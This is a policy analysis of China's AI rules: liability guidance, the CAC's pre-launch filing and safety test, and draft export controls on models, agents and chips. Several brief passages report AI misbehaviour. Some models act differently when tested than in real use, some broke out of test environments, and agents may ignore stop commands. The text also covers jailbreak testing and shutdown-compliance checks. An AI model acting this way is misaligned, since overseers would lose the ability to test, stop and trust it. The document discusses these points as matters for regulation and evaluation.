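Neither TC260's frameworks nor the agent guidelines would allow a regulator to fine the company in the example. However, Wen calls the 2026 framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. This is plausible because, according to Xinhua, the framework was drafted with help from the data and technology support centre of the CAC, the company's regulator.

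The Cybersecurity Law is fully binding, but its article on AI mostly sets duties for the government. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises the article as directing the state to improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article gives regulators a legal basis for further rules but doesn't specify how developers should build a stop function.

Ethics review places duties on developers. Rules from 2023 introduced it for certain AI applications during research and development. They require a second review by outside experts for some sensitive projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks. In April 2026, ten government departments issued measures specifically for AI, which took effect the same day. The law firm Han Kun (2026) says they turn abstract principles into procedures that organisations can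 carry out and others can check. In *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, sees a wider shift from broad principles to operational rules.

Before anyone builds a system, while changes are still easy, an ethics committee can ask who will be able to stop it. But the strictness of the review depends on the committee, and a committee inside a company may be reluctant to delay that company's product. In May 2026, TC260 added its own *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, which Morrison Foerster lists as non-mandatory.

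Courts become involved after harm has occurred. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court (2026) published a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, which guides judges in applying existing law. Its document number marks it as judicial guidance, not a formal judicial interpretation that judges could cite as a basis for a ruling. A claim against an AI provider would therefore rest on the Civil Code or another statute.

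Under Article 3, the injured person has to show that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a law provides for stricter liability. Judges should consider the setting, the system's degree of autonomy, its transparency and the scale of the risk. They should also consider which precautions the developer or provider took, which were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

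The opinion lists a system's autonomy as a factor in the provider's duty of care but does not specify whether more autonomy makes that duty heavier or lighter. Under the other factors, more autonomy often means a heavier duty, because a user who cannot foresee or interrupt an agent's actions is less likely to be at fault, and the provider chose how much freedom to give the agent. The result could be different if the user had switched off the approval step despite a clear warning.

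The court also connects liability with control in other areas. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, told reporters that liability in copyright cases must match a party's duty of care and its ability to control the system, according to China Youth Daily (2026). The law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* that judges deciding whether a physical product such as a self-driving car is defective should consider its capacity to learn by itself and the user's degree of control. Sun adds that the fault rule is meant to keep excessive liability from suppressing innovation.

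In the payment example, a court would probably ask whether the provider could have required approval for payments to new accounts and whether the employee had overridden that protection. The log would be important evidence for both sides. In December 2025, before the opinion, the Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable for false output because it had used common technical safeguards and warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The ruling gives some idea of what counts as reasonable care. If courts apply the same reasoning to agents, voluntary guidance could gain legal weight, because once most providers require approval for payments to new accounts, a provider that does not would find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

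*技术不是“免责牌”* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reports that members of the court's judicial committee said companies must not take the profits without the responsibility. They would consider holding a provider liable for ignoring an obvious infringement, even if the victim had not sent a notice.

### Can anyone test for human control?

These texts name outcomes but give no way to measure them. An engineer cannot tell from the phrase "always under human control" how fast a stop command must work, how often it may fail or who should test it. Some Chinese experts have made related criticisms. The law professor Fang Jianzhong (2026) writes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that the court's opinion leaves the standard for finding fault unclear and needs to be more workable. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, warns in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance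 that AI is harder to test for safety than traditional networks and data systems.

Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC centre that helped to draft the 2026 framework, told CCTV News (2026) that compliance testing is incomplete. Wang wants regular professional tests to check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

An evaluator could test the stop function by giving an agent 1,000 varied tasks, sending a stop command at a random moment in each and counting how often the agent carried on. With no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the evaluator could be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000. A company whose agents received 10,000 stop commands a month might still see up to 30 failures. The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use, and TC260's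 own examples show that some models do not.

Officials reply that testing has to change as the technology does. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the framework's drafters, told CCTV that tests should fit the setting and continue throughout a system's life. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. Wen similarly argues that the balance between safety and innovation is not fixed, and that precautions should be adjusted as people discover risks. A fixed test for chatbots, for example, would miss most of what can go wrong with an agent that makes payments.

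More detailed tests are also being developed. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 metrics and several kinds of test, including simulated attacks. Its authors work at China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, and submitted the proposal to an international internet standards body as an informational draft.

The reply is convincing on why TC260 should not write one fixed test into its framework, but weaker on pass marks. A regulator can update a pass mark every year. Without one, a company and its assessor can run dozens of tests and still disagree about whether the agent is controllable enough to release. Spot checks during real use would be harder for a model to recognise as tests, but by then the agent already has access to real inboxes and bank accounts.

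## What must a model pass before it is offered to the public in China?

Chinese regulators set several pass marks for what a generative model outputs, but none for human control over an AI system. Before a company offers a chatbot or an image generator to the public in China, it must register the algorithm, test the model and obtain a filing number from the CAC. This procedure is China's main tool for control over spread.

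Its legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a binding rule in force since 15 August 2023. The CAC and six other regulators issued the Measures that July, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023).

### Which services need a filing

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, Sidley's English text) covers services that use generative AI to produce text, pictures, audio, video and other content for the public in mainland China. The filing duty is slightly narrower and applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning they could shape what people think or prompt them to act together. A general chatbot easily qualifies, but a tool that only removes background noise from recordings probably does not.

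A company whose app directly calls a model that someone else has filed needs only a registration (登记) with its local CAC office. This covers, for example, a travel company whose website assistant sends every question to a filed model. A company that retrains the model first may need a filing of its own.

The shortcut now encourages companies to build on filed models, which a rule used to require. TC260's 2024 technical document on generative AI services, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, required companies that build on another firm's model to use a filed one. The national standard that succeeded it in 2025 has no such clause and only recommends that a service disclose which foundation model it uses. The Interim Measures still require foundation models to come from lawful sources. A Chinese company that builds on an unfiled foreign model is therefore not clearly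 breaking the standard, but it loses the shortcut and has to take the model through the full procedure itself.

### From application to launch

A company with a new chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It registers the algorithm under rules in force since March 2022. It reports the form of the service, the field of use and the type of algorithm, and submits a self-evaluation, according to Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.
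2. It assesses the safety of its training data, its model and the service around the model, or hires an outside evaluator to do so.
3. It applies to the CAC office in its province. The application usually includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The office checks the documents and tries out the model.
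4. The provincial office passes the application to the central CAC, which can run its own tests and issues the filing number.
5. The company launches the service and displays the model's name and filing number.

In practice, filing (*bei'an*, 备案, literally "putting on record") works more like an approval than a notification, because a company cannot lawfully open the service without a filing number.

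The Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. Companies usually plan for several months, or longer if an office sends the documents back. That is a serious delay in an industry where a model can be out of date within half a year. Under the 2025 standard, a company whose service already has a number is supposed to repeat the safety assessment in-house after an important update. This eases the problem, but it also means that the company judges its own new model.

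### The safety test

The test comes from GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended national standard that took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) gives the full text in English. The standard is formally voluntary, but TC260 wrote it to support filing, so applicants have good reason to follow it. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

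Checks begin with the training data. If more than 5 per cent of a sample from a source, such as a website, contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use that source. After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. Software also inspects at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean.

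The company then prepares three banks of questions to test the model itself. One has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out unsafe content, another has at least 500 that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update all three at least once a month. Evaluators draw random samples from each bank, and the model has to meet every pass mark. For the content questions, the standard requires evaluators to score the model's raw output, so a company cannot improve the score by filtering out unsafe answers before they reach the user.

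The test includes questions that the model should answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever a user mentions Chinese politics would fail. The requirement helps the capability goal, because such a chatbot is not much use. It also helps the state control what information spreads, because people who ask about the political system get an answer that the regulator has had a chance to check.

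The table shows how an imagined model could narrowly fail.

| Check | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Imagined result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 912 safe (91.2%) | Pass |
| Safe content, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 905 safe (90.5%) | Pass |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 287 refused (95.7%) | Pass |
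| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 16 refused (5.3%) | Fail |

The model fails because it refused one more harmless question than the 15 allowed (5 per cent of 300). The developer could retrain it to be less cautious, but it made 287 correct refusals and needed 285. If retraining leads it to answer three more of the prohibited questions, it will fail that check.

Luck also affects the result with samples this small. If the questions are independent, a model that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of harmless questions in the long run would exceed the limit in about 15 per cent of samples. One that wrongly refuses 6 per cent, and so ought to fail, would pass more than a quarter of the time. The standard allows larger samples, which would reduce both errors.

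A more basic weakness is that the company writes its own questions, which must cover every listed risk but can be easy. Testing by the CAC offices is the main safeguard against this. CSET's translators also question how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China's industry.

### What the test looks for

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk. The minimums add up to 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

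| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | 2% |
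| Company's choice | – | 870 | 43.5% |

Political and social content (the first two rows) accounts for 17 of the 31 risks, at least 42.5 per cent of all the questions, and three-quarters of the questions the standard specifically requires. Some of this content is not narrowly political. The group on core values covers subversion, harm to the national image and separatism, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Many of the discrimination questions would fit into a safety test in any country.

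No category is specifically about cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, so a company can satisfy the standard without asking its model any questions about them. Some dangerous answers could still count against a model under broader categories. For example, a recipe for a pathogen might come under terrorism or national security, and instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers might come under endangering people's health.

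The standard's cybersecurity rules mainly protect the model from attackers. The company must audit its code, look for hidden backdoors, monitor for malicious inputs and keep the system that trains the model separate from the one that serves users. A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at attacking other people's networks.

In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT, the industry ministry, began building another test. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs and invited companies and experts to help create a common testing platform. The centre plans to evaluate content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The platform will give models many unusual inputs and try to "jailbreak" them with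 prompts worded to get past their safeguards. People will oversee the automated tests.

The centre's benchmark may be more rigorous than the CAC's test, but it may test for similar things. It covers 31 risks in five categories, as does the 2025 standard, which the centre helped to draft. The benchmark probably reuses the standard's list, though Chen does not report the individual risks. None of the six dimensions is about dangerous capabilities. "Value alignment" might include whether a model follows human instructions, or it might mean socialist core values again. The benchmark is meant to help companies comply with rules, and it has not replaced the CAC's filing.

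### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 apps had completed the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. Services completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 completed in all of 2025.

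The pace also rose during the year, from an average of about 40 filings a month in the first half to 64 a month from July to October. Those averages draw on the total at the end of August, which was 1,112, including 124 from July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The figures count only successful filings, so they don't measure the failure rate or the waiting time. Still, the regulator lets through about two services a day, so it is not using the procedure to hold back the industry as a whole.

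The procedure has also spread to new kinds of product. The CAC now lists AI services that run on phones in a separate category, with seven filings in July and August and three more in September and October. The standard requires the maker of such a service to build a safety module into the device, keep logs and update the keyword list whenever the device is online. In November, Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Rules on AI companions took effect in mid-July. The first notice after that had no separate entry for companions, but the notice for September and October includes a service that imitates human interaction.

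### Duties and enforcement after launch

A company still has obligations after it receives a filing number. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service. The 2025 standard adds requirements to have staff monitor the service, provide a channel for complaints, and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited requests. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly where it could mislead the public and invisibly in the file's metadata, as HSF Kramer explains.

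The CAC enforces these duties largely through campaigns. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI applications, it dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and had more than six million items of illegal information removed, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), in the July issue of *人工智能月刊*. The first phase of the 2025 campaign led to the removal of about 3,500 products and 960,000 items. The two product counts may not be fully comparable, because "dealt with" can include milder measures than removal, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

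Content was the main concern in other actions too. In February 2026 the CAC cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, as Merits & Tree noted. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules. Local offices also act on their own. In late 2025 Shanghai's office carried out special enforcement actions to make generative AI companies comply, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

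These campaigns work only against services, because an order to delist an app does not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### What falls outside the filing duty

The duty to file applies only to services offered to the public in China. Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen trains a powerful new model. Its researchers can experiment with the model for months without a filing, and its programmers can use it to write the company's software. Publishing the weights generally requires no filing either. The laboratory does need a filing to open a chat app to people in China. A start-up in Chengdu that downloads the weights and launches a tutoring app needs its own filing, but a company in Brazil that does the same for Brazilian customers does not.

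The Measures explicitly exclude research and development and uses that are not open to the public. The CAC added this exclusion after the 2023 consultation, and Asia Society reads it as a way to encourage innovation while the party keeps control over information. The Measures are less explicit about open weights. Asia Society noted in an early analysis that they do not distinguish between companies that publish their models and those that sell access to them, and that they give publishers no specific guidance. The usual reading is that publishing weights is different from running a service that generates content. Regulators could change that reading, and *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 some analysts thought a policy shift on open-weight models might be close.

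The boundary makes some sense for control over spread, because a model that only a company's engineers can use will not sway public opinion. But it leaves out some of the riskiest moments for control over the system. TC260's examples of misbehaviour include models that broke out of test environments, and a model can do that well before its developer applies for a filing. Ethics review covers some research projects at that stage, but it has no equivalent of the question banks and pass marks.

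### Could filing become a gate for dangerous capabilities?

Compliance Week's *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that China already has a way to block the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its line of models with strong hacking abilities. If a Chinese company built something similar, the CAC would not need a new licensing system, because companies already submit their models before launch, provincial offices test them, and the CAC can withhold the number. TC260 could add cyber and biological risks to the list by revising the standard, without waiting for a general AI law.

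Chinese officials appear interested in such risks. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. TC260's voluntary frameworks have included loss of control since 2024, and Sheehan and Singer think these frameworks may preview later standards and regulations.

The objection is that the CAC built the process to check content, and that this has shaped every part of it. Asia Society inferred from the Measures that the government's top priority was controlling information, with lighter duties before launch for other risks. AI Safety in China noted that the final 2025 standards still focused on current harms and left out emerging frontier risks. This is good evidence of what the test was for, but weaker evidence of what it will become, because the authorities issued the standard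 in April 2025, before TC260 made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

The way the test works is a bigger obstacle than its history. Suppose TC260 set aside 150 of the 2,000 questions for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A model that gave a dangerous answer to every one of them, and a safe answer to everything else, would score

(2,000 − 150) ÷ 2,000 = 92.5 per cent

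and would pass. An average works tolerably for content, where one offensive answer in ten does limited damage. It works badly for risks where a single correct answer could help someone make a weapon. TC260 would need a separate and much stricter pass mark for these categories.

Questions and answers are also a poor way to measure some capabilities. To find out whether a model can break into a network, evaluators have to give it tools and a practice network and let it try, perhaps for days. They also have to shut a model down mid-task to see whether it complies, since it can describe the right behaviour and then do something else. CAC offices would need new facilities and specialists for these tests, and each application would take longer. With more than 60 filings a month, regulators could not test every service this way. They would have to select the few most capable models, for instance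 by training compute, and the current procedure has no such selection step.

A revised test could plausibly stop a company from launching a dangerous chatbot in China. It would not cover a dangerous model that the company uses internally or publishes for download, unless the government also changed when the duty to pass it begins. The objection therefore holds for the present test, but the CAC could build a better one on the same foundations, as supporters of a gate argue.

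## Which AI technology would China's draft export rules keep at home?

China's filing system does not apply to a Brazilian company that runs a Chinese model for Brazilian customers, but its export rules might. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the export catalogue. Their proposal, Announcement No. 48, would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive state data, certain agents for government and military use, and AI tools that write malicious code. It would require an export licence for the strongest unpublished models, capable agents, some chip designs and the technology behind very large computing clusters. People abroad could still use Chinese models online, so the rules would mainly affect who can own, install or buy the technology.

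### A draft list and a registration duty

The two parts of the announcement differ in legal force. The first is a draft revision of the catalogue, which has no effect until the ministries adopt it. It would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26 others. These 40 technologies include 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

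On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. Finalizing such rules can take a long time. The ministries published an earlier draft on 30 December 2022 (translated by CSET, 2023) and adopted the revision almost a year later.

The second part has applied since the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on MOFCOM's online platform before it exports any of the 40 technologies. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (MOFCOM spokesperson, 2026) lists three situations that require registration: a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. MOFCOM can add others. Companies must determine themselves whether their technology is on the list, and the requirement also covers exports already under way.

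The spokesperson described registration, which is not a licence, as a way to find out what companies want to export and to prevent potential risks, and did not mention a power to refuse. But companies have to register before they export, so MOFCOM learns about a deal while it can still intervene.

The duty also covers the technologies the draft would prohibit. A company could apparently register one of these now and export it before the ban takes effect, provided no other law forbids the export. A long comment period gives companies a reason to rush such exports, but registration would at least let MOFCOM see them.

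### From TikTok to the 2026 draft

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the Regulation on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, both of which the announcement cites, Yicai reported. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001.

AI became prominent in the catalogue in August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. On 28 August, MOFCOM and MOST added several AI techniques to the restricted list, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. TikTok uses this technique to choose each user's next video, so ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to transfer its algorithm to an American buyer.

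In December 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, deleting 34 and adding four, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). In July 2025 they added technology for making battery cathodes. According to Zhong's *New Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export published* (2025), the official reason was that sensitive sectors increasingly used cathode materials. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), interprets the addition as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in batteries.

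By the summer of 2026, officials were considering similar protection for AI. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that MOFCOM was talking to leading companies about limits on foreign access. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises the Financial Times account, which relied on two people involved in the talks. MOFCOM asked Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about limiting the transfer of important training data and foreign downloads of model weights. Foreign customers could still use the models as a service. The officials also wanted to stop Western companies from buying China's best start-ups.

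Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options still under discussion at that point, ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, companies warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls. The October draft is milder than the toughest of these options, especially on published weights. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the ministries had listened to the main companies, but this doesn't show that the warnings changed the text.

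### What the draft would prohibit

华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives the wording of two AI items whose export would be prohibited. One covers large models trained on China's "core data" and then used to provide services. The other covers high-performance agents built specifically or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Critical information infrastructure means computer systems a country cannot easily do without, such as those that run power grids and banks.

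The Data Security Law of 2021 defines "core data" as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The rules on network data define "important data", the level below, as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. The draft export rules would ban the export of models trained on core data and require a licence to export models trained on important data.

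These items should matter more to a company that builds a model for a ministry or a grid operator than to one that trains on public web pages, which they should affect little. A likely reason for the ban is that models can memorise parts of their training data, and someone who holds the weights can try to extract that data. But the quoted wording sets no minimum amount of core data. Read literally, it would keep a whole model in China even if the training data included only one core dataset among thousands of other sources.

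A third prohibited item is technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it, which can help the code get past security software. The draft restricts AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities but does not prohibit it. The difference makes sense, because finding vulnerabilities has far more defensive uses than malicious code that keeps changing its form. A hospital's security team, for example, can find and repair a flaw using the same tool an intruder would use to find it.

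### Three tests for a restricted model

A model doesn't have to involve sensitive data to need a licence. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Wind Window, reports three further tests for the core technology of large models. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
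- The model is among the ten most capable in the world.

The first figure has an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before most companies had to comply.

The compute and parameter tests can give different results because most of the largest models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many smaller networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The usual estimate of training compute includes only the parameters used for a given token, called active parameters, so it becomes 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

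Suppose a company trains a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about an eighth of the 10²⁶ compute limit. With the same design, the company would have to train on more than 330 trillion tokens to reach the limit. The model still needs a licence because it has 2 trillion parameters in total. If all of them were active, training on about 8.3 trillion tokens would reach the compute limit.

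Under the ranking test, a much smaller model can need a licence. A model with 400 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, trained on the same 40 trillion tokens, would use about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations in training, or 7 per cent of the limit. It would have a fifth of the parameters that the second test requires. It would still need a licence if better data and methods made it the ninth-ranked model in the world.

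The third test is the hardest to evade and to apply. A company can stop at 1.9 trillion parameters and estimate its compute before training, but its rank depends on what competitors release. If two rivals release better models the following month, the ninth-placed model falls to eleventh and its developer may no longer need a licence. Rankings also differ in which tasks they include and whether they count versions of one model separately. As Rong reports it, the test covers "globally leading (top 10)" models without specifying which ranking counts or on what date.

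Rong applies the tests to four models, using total parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the top ten. But the controls do not cover technology that is already public, so they do not apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to transfer it.

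A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training code, data mixture and methods secret. Those are not in the public domain, so selling them to a foreign laboratory would probably still require a licence if they count as the model's core technology.

### Agents, chips and clusters

The draft rules would restrict agent technology based on what it can do. Rong lists three technologies, each with its own set of limits. The rules would restrict exports of any agent technology that meets all the limits in one set.

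| Agent technology | Scale | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps | At least 80% accuracy in dividing the task; at least 90% success on the steps |
| Cooperation | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice the time one agent would take; at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing a tool; at least 90% success when combining three or more |

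The planning limit is lower than it looks. If an agent succeeds at each of 20 steps with a probability of 90 per cent, and one failure ruins the task, its chance of finishing is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

An agent that fails seven times out of eight could therefore count as advanced enough to need a licence. Real agents would do better because they can notice an error and try again. Still, the calculation suggests that the limit could cover many ordinary office agents as well as the best ones.

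The same limits help to define the "high-performance" agents whose technology the draft would ban from export. Suppose a company sells an agent that plans 25 steps and meets the quality limits. The company would need a licence to export the technology if the agent books business travel, and could not export it at all if it built the agent mainly to run a power grid. The ban would not cover a weaker agent for the grid, though other secrecy rules might apply.

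Chips and clusters appear only among the restricted technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technology for 2.5D and 3D AI chips. A 2.5D chip has several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base, while a 3D chip has them stacked. Both designs shorten the distance data travels between processor and memory.

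The draft also restricts technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI calculations. Connecting so many takes its own expertise, because the chips must constantly exchange results and some will fail during a training run that lasts weeks. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says that companies expanding abroad would face more clearly defined restrictions. MOFCOM says the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology, so a company could sell a finished chip abroad without a licence under this catalogue, but would need one to sell the technology for designing it.

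### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Suppose a bank in Malaysia wants to use a restricted Chinese model whose weights are not public. If the bank sends its questions to the developer through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's, the weights stay with the developer and MOFCOM does not treat the service as an export of model technology. If the bank wants to run the model on its own servers to keep customer records in-house, the developer has to give it the weights and needs a licence to do so.

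| How people abroad get the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or rented online software | Not an export of model technology |
| Lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Not an export of model technology |
| Developer installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Export; an automatic licence is possible |
| Customer abroad installs a restricted, unpublished model | Export; an ordinary licence |
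| Developer publishes a restricted model for the first time | Export; an automatic licence |
| Anyone downloads technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

An ordinary licence can take months. Under the technology regulation, the authorities have 30 working days to review an application. The company may hold substantive negotiations with the buyer and sign a contract only after they approve it. The authorities then have another 15 working days to check the contract. MOFCOM promises that technology under an automatic licence can "basically" leave China as soon as the company reports it (即报即出).

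Automatic licences would also cover joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. They would cover sending chip designs to foreign factories for manufacture, too. Without that exception, a rule meant to protect Chinese chip designers could stop them from getting their chips made.

MOFCOM promises further help to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China initiated, when they need technology for training, sharing and joint rule-making. This gives governments that want Chinese AI another reason to join.

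By treating a service differently from a transfer, the draft rules protect China's hold on the weights better than they protect what the model can do. A foreign competitor with API access could still train its own model on the answers, unless the developer noticed and cut it off. But excluding services from the rules lets the developer keep most of its foreign business. It stands to lose only the customers who insist on running a closed model themselves, such as banks, hospitals and governments with strict data rules.

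Company takeovers are the other main target. Rong writes that Manus, the agent developer, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to be bought by Meta for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars. After the Chinese authorities blocked the sale, Manus announced in August 2026 that it would remain independent. Under No. 48, a company in China with agent technology above the limits now has to register before a foreign buyer takes control. Rong contrasts the catalogue, which specifies the technology the state regards as a core national asset, with the State Council's outbound investment rules, in force since July, which regulate how companies move abroad.

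### The first registrations

The registration duty was in use within a week. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). The duty covers open releases because they license the model to everyone, including people abroad.

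The article probably goes too far in calling the outcome an approval. Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, and MOFCOM's stated procedure only requires a company to register. Still, a chatbot filing is also formally a record, but works as an approval in practice. Two quick registrations by well-known companies show that the new duty did not immediately stop open releases, but they don't show what MOFCOM would do with a model it considered dangerous.

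### Misuse, commercial advantage or leverage

MOFCOM's first reason for the AI items is to keep the technology "secure and controllable". The spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI-generated malicious code against government, defence and infrastructure systems, and that the technology could endanger national and common security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained it. The spokesperson also repeated the standard aim of keeping AI "always under human control". The ministry also wants to prevent *shikong* (loss of control), which here means technology getting into the wrong hands. An export licence limits who can obtain the technology. It doesn't help a user stop a misbehaving agent, so it can serve human control only indirectly, by keeping some dangerous tools away from people who would misuse them.

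This explanation fits the items on malicious code and vulnerabilities better than it fits the tests for large models. Published weights are the easiest for criminals to misuse, yet the draft gives new open releases an automatic licence, while a closed model that a foreign bank installs under contract faces the slower procedure. If misuse were the main concern, the draft should treat open releases more strictly than closed models.

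The ranking test is also a strange measure of danger, because a model does not become safer when ten others overtake it. A defender of the draft could reply that controlling an overtaken model achieves little, since criminals can get a better one elsewhere. But that reasoning should also apply to the ninth-best model, at least if criminals can get some of the eight above it.

Both features make more sense as protection for a commercial and technological lead. The ninth-best model is worth protecting from competitors even if eight are better, and MOFCOM's promise to remove technology that is no longer advanced fits this aim. Controls can still protect closed weights as trade secrets, but published weights are no longer secret and help Chinese models to spread. The solar items also fit a commercial aim, although MOFCOM justifies them by the growing use of solar technology in defence and space.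 Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times openly speak of preventing an "outflow of core technologies", and officials and experts in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) name protecting such technologies as one of the aims.

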